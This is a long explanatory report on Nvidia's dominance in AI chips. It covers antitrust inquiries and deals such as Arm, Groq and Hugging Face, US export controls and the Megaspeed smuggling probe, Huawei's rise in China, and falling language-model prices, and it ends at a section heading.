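Holding most of a market is legal in the United States and the European Union. A dominant company breaks the law when it keeps rivals out by means other than a better or cheaper product, for example by punishing customers who also buy elsewhere. European law also forbids a dominant company from imposing unfair prices or terms. Acquisitions come under separate rules, which let an authority oppose a deal that would probably weaken competition, even if neither company has done anything wrong.

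Authorities in the US, the EU, Britain, France, South Korea and China have looked into Nvidia's business practices, according to Kirkwood. The US and French inquiries were still open in late October 2026.

### The US inquiry into how Nvidia sells chips

The US Justice Department sent Nvidia questionnaires in 2024. Kirkwood writes that it followed them with a subpoena that September, though Nvidia said at the time that it had not received one. Officials were concerned that Nvidia made it hard for customers to switch suppliers and penalised those that didn't use its chips exclusively. They also asked whether customers got better prices and supply if they used only Nvidia's technology or bought its complete systems. Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the inquiry has since widened to Nvidia's acquisitions and its stakes in other firms.

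A discount for exclusive customers can shut out a rival even when the rival's chips are cheap. Suppose a cloud company needs 10,000 chips. Nvidia charges $30,000 per chip, but only $27,000 if the company buys all of them from Nvidia, so the full order would cost $270 million. AMD can supply only 1,000 chips. If the company buys those, it loses the discount and pays Nvidia $270 million for the other 9,000. AMD would have to give its chips away to match Nvidia's offer.

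If AMD could fill the whole order, it could win the sale by charging less than $27,000 a chip, and the discount would be ordinary price competition. But the rival designers share the same crowded factories, so they can often supply only part of what a large customer needs. In a shortage, Nvidia could get the same result without a discount by delivering first to customers that buy nothing from its rivals.

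None of this has been proven. The public record consists mostly of questions officials reportedly asked, with no contracts or messages to support them. Nvidia said in 2024 that it wins on merit and that customers can choose whatever suits them best. Its largest customers openly buy from its rivals. Anthropic had already ordered about a million TPUs when Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in it, so Nvidia evidently doesn't punish every customer that uses other suppliers. Nvidia could more easily pressure a small cloud company, because losing its orders would barely affect Nvidia.

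In November 2026, the news site *Semafor* reported on three Justice Department proceedings that could affect Nvidia, one of them an antitrust inquiry (Seyfferth, 2026). On 6 December, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the department had no evidence that Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had committed a crime (ABC News, *Blanche*, 2026). He was speaking mainly about investigations into chip smuggling. His remark gives little indication of how the antitrust inquiry will end, because the department normally brings cases over mergers or a single company's conduct as civil suits, which it can win without proving a crime.

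Kirkwood argues that politics could stop these inquiries, since governments that want more AI computing depend on Nvidia to supply it. The department told Reuters in October that it would keep prioritising the advancement of "Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. But that autumn it was also asking about two of Nvidia's deals. Asking questions takes little effort, so this is only weak evidence against Kirkwood's prediction, and a lawsuit would be much stronger evidence.

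### France, China and other authorities

French investigators raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023, during a broader inquiry into cloud computing that later led to a separate case about Nvidia. In mid-2024 the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, published a study of generative AI. The authority expressed concern about the industry's dependence on CUDA, which ties existing code to Nvidia's chips, and about Nvidia's investments in specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave.

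Accounts of that study differ. Kirkwood writes that the authority found Nvidia to be "likely abusing" its dominance through price fixing, production restrictions, unfair contract terms and discrimination. SOMO's *Nvidia’s Investment Boom*, by a Dutch research group critical of corporate power, describes the dependence on CUDA only as a risk of abuse. The milder description is safer because a market study surveys a sector and doesn't rule that one company broke the law.

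Umberto Berkani, the head of the authority's investigators, said in July 2026 that the case against Nvidia was nearing its end but gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). Stan still listed the French probe among Nvidia's open cases on 28 October. An investigation may end in formal charges, which the company can contest before any decision, or in no charges.

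China's inquiry concerned Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, which makes the networking equipment that moves data between servers. Nvidia agreed to the $6.9 billion deal in 2019 and completed it in 2020. The Chinese regulator approved the purchase on the condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms and not force buyers of its GPUs to buy Mellanox products. In December 2024 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia had kept these commitments, and in September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law. Nvidia said it complied with the law in all respects.

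Kirkwood writes that some observers saw the inquiry as retaliation for US export restrictions, and that China dropped it after trade agreements with the US. The timing makes the preliminary finding hard to rely on. The regulator might have had strong evidence of harm to Chinese buyers and still dropped the case in exchange for a trade concession, or it might have opened the case on weak evidence to gain leverage in trade talks.

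Other authorities have not gone as far. The European Commission began informally collecting views on the GPU market in 2023. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority counted over 90 partnerships and investments among Nvidia and five other large technology companies, and worried that companies that control essential inputs could restrict access to them. It said it would monitor AI chips but had taken no formal action by December 2025.

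### Arm: a supplier of Nvidia's rivals

In September 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy the British company Arm for $40 billion. Arm designs central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run most ordinary software, and licenses the designs to companies that make their own chips. Arm did not compete directly with Nvidia, so the merger would have added almost nothing to the concentration index in any market. The European Commission nevertheless opened an in-depth investigation in October 2021, and the FTC sued to block the deal that December. The companies abandoned the deal in February 2022.

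The regulators feared that Nvidia would use Arm to foreclose competition. Many of Nvidia's rivals build their chips on Arm's designs and share their plans with Arm in the process. As Arm's owner, Nvidia could have charged them more, delayed their access to new designs, or learned what they were working on.

Nvidia might have an incentive to give rivals bad terms if it owned Arm, even though an independent Arm would not. Suppose Arm earns $50 on each server chip that a rival sells, while Nvidia earns $2,000 when a customer buys its system instead. An independent Arm loses $50 whenever bad terms make a rival lose a sale. If Nvidia owns Arm, it loses the same $50 but gains $2,000 whenever the lost customer buys from Nvidia. Foreclosing rivals is therefore profitable if more than one in 40 of those customers buy from Nvidia.

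Nvidia said that it would keep Arm's open licensing and neutrality towards customers, and that the combined company would invest more in new designs. The merger could also have helped Nvidia integrate Arm's processors with its own GPUs. But Nvidia has since got much of that benefit with a licence, and it sells its own Arm-based CPUs, including Vera, which was shipping by August 2026. Better integration was therefore a poor argument for allowing the merger, because Nvidia could achieve much of it without merging.

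SOMO suggests that Arm's growth since 2022 shows regulatory scrutiny can allow innovation to develop. But demand for nearly every kind of chip also grew in those years, and Arm might have grown just as fast if Nvidia had acquired it. The clearer benefit of the scrutiny is that Nvidia's competitors don't have to license their processor designs from Nvidia.

### Groq: a possible future competitor

Groq is an American start-up that developed the language processing unit (LPU), an inference chip designed to use less power than a GPU. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired key employees, including its president and its founder, Jonathan Ross. News reports put the price at $20 billion. The licence is non-exclusive, so Groq may license the same technology to others.

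Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that department officials have been asking whether Nvidia chose a licence and hiring deal with Groq to avoid merger review. In the US, companies planning a large acquisition must notify the government and wait before they complete it. Hiring people doesn't require notification, and a non-exclusive licence usually doesn't either. But under the rules, officials must disregard any arrangement that companies adopt to avoid notification and judge the transaction by its substance, so Nvidia's reasons for choosing a licence matter legally. The department can also challenge an acquisition that weakens competition even if no notification was required.

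Huang said that Nvidia was "not acquiring Groq as a company". Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal replied that it had acquired Groq "in all but name". Nvidia's accounts partly support the senators. SOMO reports that Nvidia recorded the deal at about $17 billion, of which about $14 billion was goodwill, the part of a price that exceeds the value of the assets a buyer can list separately. Under US accounting rules, goodwill arises only when a company acquires a business, so Nvidia's accountants evidently decided that the deal met that condition, although competition law uses its own tests.

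Any harm from Nvidia's deal with Groq would come from the loss of a future competitor. If Nvidia had 81% of the AI chip market and Groq 0.5%, a full merger would have added 81 points to the concentration index (2 × 81 × 0.5), less than the 100 that trigger the presumption against a merger. The index is based on current sales, so it doesn't account for what Groq might have sold later.

Even a small chance of strong competition can be worth a lot to buyers. Nvidia's data-centre revenue is running at about $430 billion a year. If Groq had a 5% chance of forcing Nvidia to cut its prices by 10%, its independence would have been worth about $2.2 billion a year, on average, to Nvidia's customers, and Nvidia would have gained as much from its disappearance.

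Nvidia paid about two and a half times Groq's latest valuation of $6.9 billion. That price would make sense if Nvidia wanted to remove a competitor, or if Groq's chip was worth more with Nvidia's sales force, software and manufacturing contracts behind it. In August 2026, eight months after the licence, Nvidia announced that a system called Groq 3 LPX was in full production. Groq would have had trouble matching this alone, because the leading factories and memory suppliers were sold out. So the deal may have made Groq's design available to more customers, and sooner, but they now have to buy it from Nvidia.

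A normal merger review would at least have delayed the deal while officials examined these arguments. Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, for example, took more than a year to complete. Groq's founder and president already worked for Nvidia by the time the FTC began looking at such licence-and-hire deals across the technology industry in January 2026. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division also called attempts to get around merger review a red flag.

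### Hugging Face: where developers get open models

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open-weight models, along with widely used software for downloading and running them. More than 18 million people use it, and it holds over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026).

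The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue, according to *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026). That revenue is roughly $150 million, which Nvidia earns in gross profit from about $200 million in sales, or less than 0.2% of its data-centre revenue in a single quarter. Nvidia is therefore buying Hugging Face mainly for the developers who use the site and for what they will do next, which also concerns the Justice Department. Stan reports that officials want to know whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a "fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt rivals.

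Huang promised that the site will stay open to every model builder and support several clouds and kinds of chip. Developers won't have to use Nvidia's hardware to build on it or deploy models through it. Shutting out models and tools made for other chips, the most obvious form of foreclosure, would break this promise.

Subtler steering might not. Nvidia could make its own chips the suggested option when a developer deploys a model, or have Hugging Face's engineers get new models working well on Nvidia's chips months before they do the same for AMD's. Developers could still choose other chips, but doing so would take more work. That would raise switching costs for companies that rely on Hugging Face's software and let Nvidia charge more for its chips.

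The site also collects data on what companies download, and Gartner's *First Take* (2026) advises them to plan for Nvidia to own it. From that data, Nvidia could learn which models are becoming popular and which companies are working on them. If the data also showed which companies were preparing to use a rival's chips, Nvidia's sales staff could contact them.

Developers could leave Hugging Face, since anyone can copy the models, subject to their licences, and other sites can host them. Michael Monaghan, an investor quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), argues that developers stay because the site is neutral about chips. But a mass departure would take coordination, because people go where the models and the other people already are. noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* points out that Hugging Face's software library has the site's address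 built in as the default source for downloads. A programmer can easily change this, but changing it across thousands of projects would be tedious.

Nvidia also has less need to steer than a smaller chip company would. With about 81% of the market, it can expect around $81 of every extra $100 that open models bring in for chip sellers, even if the site is neutral. Steering could win it only part of the other $19. However, those sales also keep its competitors in business, and without those competitors Nvidia could charge more for everything else.

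The efficiency case is strongest at the model layer. SiliconANGLE argues that the tools around open models mostly aren't good enough for large companies, and that Nvidia's money would improve them in ways that benefit users of any chip. Demaitre (2026) reports in *NVIDIA plans to acquire Hugging Face and keep AI development platform open* that Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, hopes open models can become an alternative to developers' closed APIs. If that happens, the purchase could give customers more models to choose from but fewer chips.

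Nvidia might have achieved some of this by investing without taking control. It had already joined a 2023 funding round that valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion. In 2025 Hugging Face turned down another $500 million from Nvidia, reportedly because it didn't want one dominant investor (Fortune, 2026). A year later Delangue approached Huang about a sale. Hugging Face may have changed its mind because it needed a much richer owner, or simply because $12.9 billion was hard to refuse.

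As noze notes, the promises are for now only statements in a blog post. They have no end date, but nobody is assigned to monitor them, there is no penalty for breaking them, and users have no evident way to enforce them. They could become binding if Nvidia offered them to the authorities as a condition of approval.

### Stakes in customers and financing for cloud companies

According to SOMO, Nvidia took part in 283 funding rounds for 241 companies between 2021 and 2025 and received shares in most of them. It invested four times in Cohere and three times in Mistral, both of which develop models. Nvidia had also invested in nine of the ten best-funded companies on Forbes' April 2026 list of promising private AI firms. The Financial Times estimated in May 2026 that Nvidia had committed about $90 billion to investments and partnerships in 16 months.

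Nvidia reportedly cut its planned investment in OpenAI from $100 billion to $30 billion in March 2026. If OpenAI still installs 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems, $30 billion would cover about 9% of their cost, which would make it even harder to defend the claim that OpenAI saved 30% by threatening to use TPUs.

Nvidia has also invested in its competitors, including $5 billion in Intel in September 2025 for about 4% of the company. In theory, owning part of a rival weakens the incentive to compete with it, but the effect of a stake this small is slight. If Nvidia took $100 in profit from Intel, it would lose only about $4 through its shares. The stake would matter more if it came with influence over Intel's decisions or with information about its plans.

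Nvidia's loans and guarantees to smaller cloud companies raise a more serious problem. These firms buy chips with borrowed money, and lenders charge them high rates because nobody knows how much the chips will earn in five years. Nvidia's agreement to buy any capacity CoreWeave leaves unsold reduces that risk. LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (August 2026) reported that Nvidia's financing for such companies could expose it to an antitrust suit.

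Suppose a cloud company borrows $30,000 to buy a chip and repays it after four years. If Nvidia's backing cuts the interest rate from 12% to 8%, the company saves $1,200 a year, or $4,800 in all. AMD must then provide similar backing or sell an equally good chip for about $4,800 less. By itself, the backing works like a price cut and benefits the cloud company. It becomes a market foreclosure problem if it depends on buying only from Nvidia, or if the company fears losing it by ordering from someone else. An investigator would mainly need to establish whether Nvidia's agreements contain such conditions.

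The financing also increases competition in cloud computing. Without it, companies such as CoreWeave and Lambda might be much smaller, and businesses that rent AI computing would depend more on Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Those three design their own chips, so Nvidia has a strong incentive to support cloud companies that don't. Start-ups that rent GPUs have more providers to choose from, though many of these offer only Nvidia's chips.

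### What remedies would change for a buyer

A competition authority can try to block a merger before it takes effect, which in the US usually means going to court. This is the simplest remedy because the authority doesn't have to supervise anyone afterwards. If officials stopped the purchase of Hugging Face, chip prices would not change at first, but developers would keep a site whose owner doesn't sell GPUs. Hugging Face would still need money and might look for another buyer. If that buyer were a cloud company, it could have a similar interest in steering developers to its own chips.

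Divestiture forces a company to sell a business or stake it already holds. Selling its shares in CoreWeave and similar companies would reduce Nvidia's influence over what they buy, but those companies might have to pay more to borrow. Mellanox would be harder to separate after six years as part of Nvidia. Nvidia's networking business took in more than $31 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, and Nvidia sells its chips, switches and cables as one system. Selling Mellanox would help customers who want to combine Nvidia's GPUs with another company's network only if the parts still worked well together.

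Ordering a sale would not undo the Groq deal very well either. An authority could order Nvidia to end its licence, but it could not order the engineers to return to Groq. It might help buyers more by requiring Nvidia to let other chip designers use the improvements Nvidia has made to Groq's technology since the deal.

Access commitments let a deal or a business continue under rules. For Hugging Face, they could require equal technical support for rival chips, neutral search results and a barrier between the site's user data and Nvidia's sales staff. A developer would then face no extra work in moving to AMD's chips or to TPUs. Such rules need a monitor who understands the software, since a six-month delay in supporting a rival's chip might be sabotage or an ordinary engineering backlog. Another weakness, shown by the Mellanox conditions, is that a government can later use open-ended commitments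 as leverage in a trade dispute.

An authority could require Nvidia to let other companies' chips run CUDA code and to document what those chips need to run it. That would lower switching costs for every customer with existing CUDA code, including those too small to pay for porting. Nvidia would object that it spent many years and a lot of money on CUDA, and that companies will invest less in such software if they expect to be made to share it.

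An authority could also forbid discounts and priority deliveries that depend on exclusivity. In the earlier example, suppose AMD's 1,000 chips cost $20,000 each. If Nvidia kept its price at $27,000 without requiring exclusivity, a company that bought from both would pay $263 million instead of $270 million. But Nvidia might withdraw the discount and charge everyone $30,000. The company would then pay $290 million with AMD's chips or $300 million without them, both more than the original $270 million. Customers would gain only later, if AMD used the new orders to grow into a stronger competitor.

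While the factories are full, a customer newly free to buy from AMD or Google may still have to wait. The pace of the inquiries also matters, because customers signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars in the more than three years between the French raid and the autumn of 2026. Even after a ruling against Nvidia, many of them would still be committed to the chips they had already ordered.

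## Chip export controls and the case for few suppliers

Nvidia's dominance worries antitrust officials, but it helps officials who want to control where powerful chips go. A government can enforce a rule on AI chips only if it can reach every company able to supply them, and few companies currently can. The United States relies on this small number of suppliers to enforce its export controls. It first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and it widened the restrictions a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export licences.

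### Why chips are easier to control than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that computing power is easier to govern than data and algorithms, the other inputs developers need to build a model. Once someone publishes a dataset or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and no authority can get the copies back. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them and owners can keep others from using them. Two people also can't use the same computing power at once. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips in large data centres, which are hard to hide.

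Concentrated supply makes AI chips easier to regulate. Sastry and colleagues cited the dominance of Nvidia (then with more than 90% of data-centre GPUs), TSMC and ASML. By comparison, they noted, each nuclear good under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Regulators could also exempt ordinary electronics, because data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022.

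Suppose a front company tries to buy restricted chips, and a supplier's checks catch such buyers 80% of the time. If there is one supplier, the attempt fails 80% of the time. If there are ten and each checks independently, the front company can try all of them, and the chance that all ten refuse is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). Suppliers that shared the names of rejected buyers would stop more attempts, though a smuggler can register a new company.

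Sastry and colleagues also describe uses that go well beyond trade policy. Governments could keep an international register of AI chips from the factory onwards, or require several parties to approve a risky training run. These ideas are mostly untried. US export controls are the largest test of the argument so far, although their purpose is to preserve a national advantage over China and they don't require anyone to build safer models. (A separate argument for concentration, that fewer developers would race less, concerns models rather than chips.)

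### The rules in December 2026

Whoever ships a controlled chip must apply for the licence. That may be the designer, a server maker or a reseller.

| Transaction | Rule |
|---|---|
| Exporting chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 from the US to China | Licence; officials decide case by case if the seller meets certain conditions |
| Exporting faster chips to China | Licence; officials normally refuse |
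| Supplying controlled chips to a company outside China whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China | Licence; officials normally refuse |
| Supplying controlled chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | Licence, with an exception for qualifying US-headquartered buyers |
| Supplying a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies | Licence, wherever the data centre is |

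The first row comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026). Before then, officials presumed they would refuse these sales too. Chips must stay below limits on how fast they can read memory and on total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The TPP limit is 21,000. An H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia's newer B200 is well above the limit.

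The conditions are strict. For each product, a seller may ship to China at most half as many units as it has shipped to customers in the US. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The seller must also certify that the exports won't delay US orders or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users, which is hard to promise when TSMC's advanced lines are fully booked.

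The rule in the third row is older, but companies were unsure whether it still applied after Washington dropped a broader set of rules in 2025. The bureau confirmed in May 2026 that it did, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). The measures in the last two rows took effect on 19 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes them in detail. The same interim final rule formally abolished a January 2025 plan for worldwide chip licensing, including its controls on the trained parameters of AI models. US policy therefore now concentrates on hardware, in line with Sastry and colleagues' argument.

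### Factories abroad and rented chips

Most of these chips come from Taiwan, where US law would not normally apply. But the foreign direct product rule extends US export law to chips made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. TSMC can't make advanced chips without American equipment, so it has to comply. In October 2023 the bureau added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to its list of restricted companies. Foundries then needed a US licence to send them chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

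Foundries must also presume that certain advanced processors are controlled data-centre chips unless an approved designer or other evidence shows otherwise. The November 2026 rule gives them fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Controls like these work best when one company makes nearly all the chips they cover. If AI chips came from thirty foundries in fifteen countries, US officials would have to check thirty sets of customers, and some of those foundries might manage without American equipment.

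Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid the controls by renting chips abroad. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the bureau had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A developer in Beijing could therefore train a model on Nvidia's best chips in a Malaysian data centre without any chip entering China. Cloud computing is less concentrated worldwide than chip manufacture, and a rule on chip sales did not cover what a data centre's owner did with the chips afterwards.

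The new limit is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s, shared by all of a data centre's Chinese-headquartered customers. At 30% of peak speed, 760 H200s would take about 14 years to do 10²⁶ operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with that much computation. The limit should stop the largest training runs while leaving room for smaller ones and for everyday use. The rule counts linked data centres as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by dividing a training run among connected sites. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

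A seller needs this licence only if it has "knowledge" of how the data centre will use the chips. Under US export law, knowledge includes being aware that a use is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by ignoring obvious signs. But officials still depend on suppliers to ask customers questions whose answers could lose the supplier a sale.

### Megaspeed and the Nvidia subpoenas

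The best-known smuggling investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia's chips. The Department of Justice (2026) described the investigation in a joint statement with the Commerce Department. Commerce began investigating possible export violations in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and US agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

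*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that describes a less orderly sequence. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the Commerce agents on the case, saying that Jeff Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case according to the rules, according to a Commerce official. Some officials thought that Nvidia's contact with the agents broke the usual procedure and might damage the case. Commerce then paused its investigation at the Justice Department's request.

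The two accounts agree that the Justice Department took over but differ on what led to it. The departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting, but their statement doesn't mention Teter's emails or a pause, so it neither confirms nor refutes the most serious part of the Times' account. Even if that account is entirely right, the order of events doesn't prove that the emails caused the pause. Prosecutors often ask other agencies to stand back from a criminal case, and a criminal case can lead to heavier penalties than Commerce can impose. House Democrats have asked for records that might settle the matter, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

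Nobody had announced charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia by 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Reuters reported that Megaspeed had recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware subject to the China controls, but the size of the contracts is not evidence of smuggling. Before the November rule, Megaspeed could lawfully have rented out computing to Chinese customers from data centres outside China, so investigators would need further evidence, such as chips shipped to China without a licence. Jensen Huang told members of Congress that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips, and that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to customers it believed would divert them, according to ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026).

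In the weeks before December, the Justice Department sent Nvidia subpoenas. Prosecutors are treating the company as a witness, not a target, according to *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. They want information about Megaspeed and the alleged diversion of servers made by Super Micro Computer, which builds systems around Nvidia's chips. Super Micro said that it was cooperating and that Megaspeed had never been its customer. Nvidia said it cooperates with all government requests for information.

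These events partly support the argument for few suppliers. Investigators could ask one company for much of the sales trail, and that company could cut off a suspect customer without waiting for a court. But Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed until June 2025, though Commerce had begun its inquiry in 2024. Smuggling also happens further down the supply chain, among server makers, resellers and cloud companies, where there are many more firms to watch. The departments count 17 defendants in six cases involving billions of dollars' worth of chips. Those prosecutions show that the government can catch smugglers, but not what share it catches.

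### Nvidia's influence on the rules

The government needs Nvidia's records to trace chips and its engineers to explain what the chips can do. It also wants Nvidia to keep supplying American AI companies. This gives Nvidia influence over the officials who regulate it. Sastry and colleagues warned that companies might try to capture a system for controlling computing power. The Justice Department now depends on Nvidia as a witness while investigating the company's competitive conduct. No public evidence shows that one inquiry has affected the other, but the prosecutors' position would be easier if they could get the same information from someone else.

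A dominant company also has more reason to lobby. If looser rules would bring chip designers $10 billion in extra profit, a firm with 81% of the market could expect about $8.1 billion of it. Each of ten equal firms could expect only $1 billion and would be tempted to let the others pay for the lobbying.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded President Trump to allow sales of the H200 to China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the resulting rule describes the permitted chips as the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents, effectively defining the category by one company's product. Huang argues that the US should protect national security while competing abroad and maximising exports. That argument serves Nvidia's interests, but it could still be correct, because a Chinese developer that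 depends on American chips is easier to cut off later than one that doesn't.

The November 2026 rule is evidence against the idea that Nvidia controls the policy. It restricts sales to data centres in five countries and closes the rental route, and both measures probably reduce Nvidia's business. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule came out days after the Times' report on Megaspeed, when Congress was paying close attention. Nvidia may have more influence over technical decisions that few people notice than over widely reported ones.

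Enforcement probably doesn't require a single dominant designer. The January rule applies to both AMD's MI325X and Nvidia's H200, and Google's TPUs also come from an American company that uses TSMC. If AMD and Google each took a quarter of the market from Nvidia, officials would have three large companies to supervise instead of one. They could also consult rival engineers when Nvidia said a rule was unworkable. Nuclear export controls work, though imperfectly, with many more manufacturers. Control over manufacturing comes mainly from TSMC and ASML, so antitrust action against Nvidia would do little to weaken it. A rival that doesn't depend on either of them would be a much bigger problem for enforcement.

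### Huawei and a separate Chinese supply chain

Sastry and colleagues expected that cutting China off from AI chips would give it more incentive to build a supply chain free of US involvement. They thought building one would be very hard, but that it could eventually reduce the ability to govern AI through computing power.

Nvidia's share of AI chips for Chinese data centres fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28%, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia had 55% in 2025, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says it had about 95% before the export controls. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips to China in those six months, down 44% from a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up 86%, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). Nvidia's shipments therefore fell by about 530,000 while Huawei's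 rose by about 260,000. In ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Huawei's Eric Xu claims that its Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, although Huawei concedes that data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect.

US export controls only partly explain Nvidia's falling share of the Chinese market. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) also cites Beijing's promotion of domestic chips and its requirement that Chinese companies get approval to import Nvidia's. Beijing might have backed Huawei even without US restrictions, but the controls made American supply unreliable, which gave Chinese buyers a reason to accept chips they would otherwise have rejected. Nvidia's shipments also fell in the half-year after Washington moved to allow H200 sales. This suggests that lifting a restriction doesn't restore the earlier dependence on American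 chips, though the strict licence conditions may explain some of the drop.

Unit counts exaggerate how far China has moved away from Nvidia, because one Huawei chip doesn't do as much work as one of Nvidia's best. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported in July that Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models. The IDC figures also probably miss smuggled chips and leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. At an assumed $40,000 a chip, Megaspeed's contracts alone would pay for about 330,000 chips, equal to nearly half of Nvidia's shipments to China in the first half of 2026. US controls can therefore still slow the training of the strongest Chinese models, even as they become less able to limit everyday use.

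The controls have made China's chip market less concentrated. Nvidia and Huawei together contributed about 3,400 points to its concentration index in 2025 and about 1,900 in the first half of 2026. Chinese customers haven't gained much bargaining power from this, because they can't credibly threaten to buy from Nvidia when either government may block the sale. Huawei's growth also means an international chip register of the kind Sastry and colleagues describe would need Beijing's agreement as well as Washington's. A register based on TSMC's output would miss the chips China makes for itself.

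## Prices and switching in the market for language models

Companies that pay to use language models have many more suppliers to choose from than companies that buy AI chips, and the price of a given level of model performance has fallen steeply. Much of the evidence comes from the OECD's June 2026 brief, which also provided the developer counts that made the model market look fairly contestable. It is harder to establish whether customers switch developers and whether the competition will last.

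### The best model at each price

The OECD's "AI Economic Frontier", introduced by André and colleagues in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (2025), is the best performance available at each price. Suppose model A scores 50 on an index of common benchmarks and costs $5 per million tokens, B also scores 50 but costs $1, and C scores 70 and costs $8. B and C are on the frontier, but A is excluded because B has the same score at a lower price. If a new developer offered a model that scored 70 for $3, it would replace C on the frontier.

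Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers rose from 9 to 47 and the number of active models from 22 to 453. Many of these models probably put little pressure on prices, since customers have no reason to choose a model that is both worse and more expensive than another. The frontier excludes such models, and the number of developers on it grew from two to eight. These developers include large technology companies and specialised newcomers from the United States and China.

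The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by roughly half every year. Quality adjustment means comparing the prices of similar performance. If a customer switches to a much better model at the same price per token, the quality-adjusted price falls.

Developers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, so a model has no single price. According to *AIKoD data*, the documentation for an OECD database of models, the OECD combines the two by giving input prices a weight of 75% and output prices 25%, with a further multiplier on output for reasoning models. Without that multiplier, a model that costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens has a combined price of $4. A customer that sends short questions and receives long reports pays much more than $4 per million tokens.

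Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found a much larger price drop in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. The lowest price for a model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years, but most customers didn't stay at that level of performance. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one interface, the average price customers paid per token was fairly stable during 2025. Customers mostly used the lower prices to get better models rather than to reduce their bills.

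### Why a customer's bill can still rise

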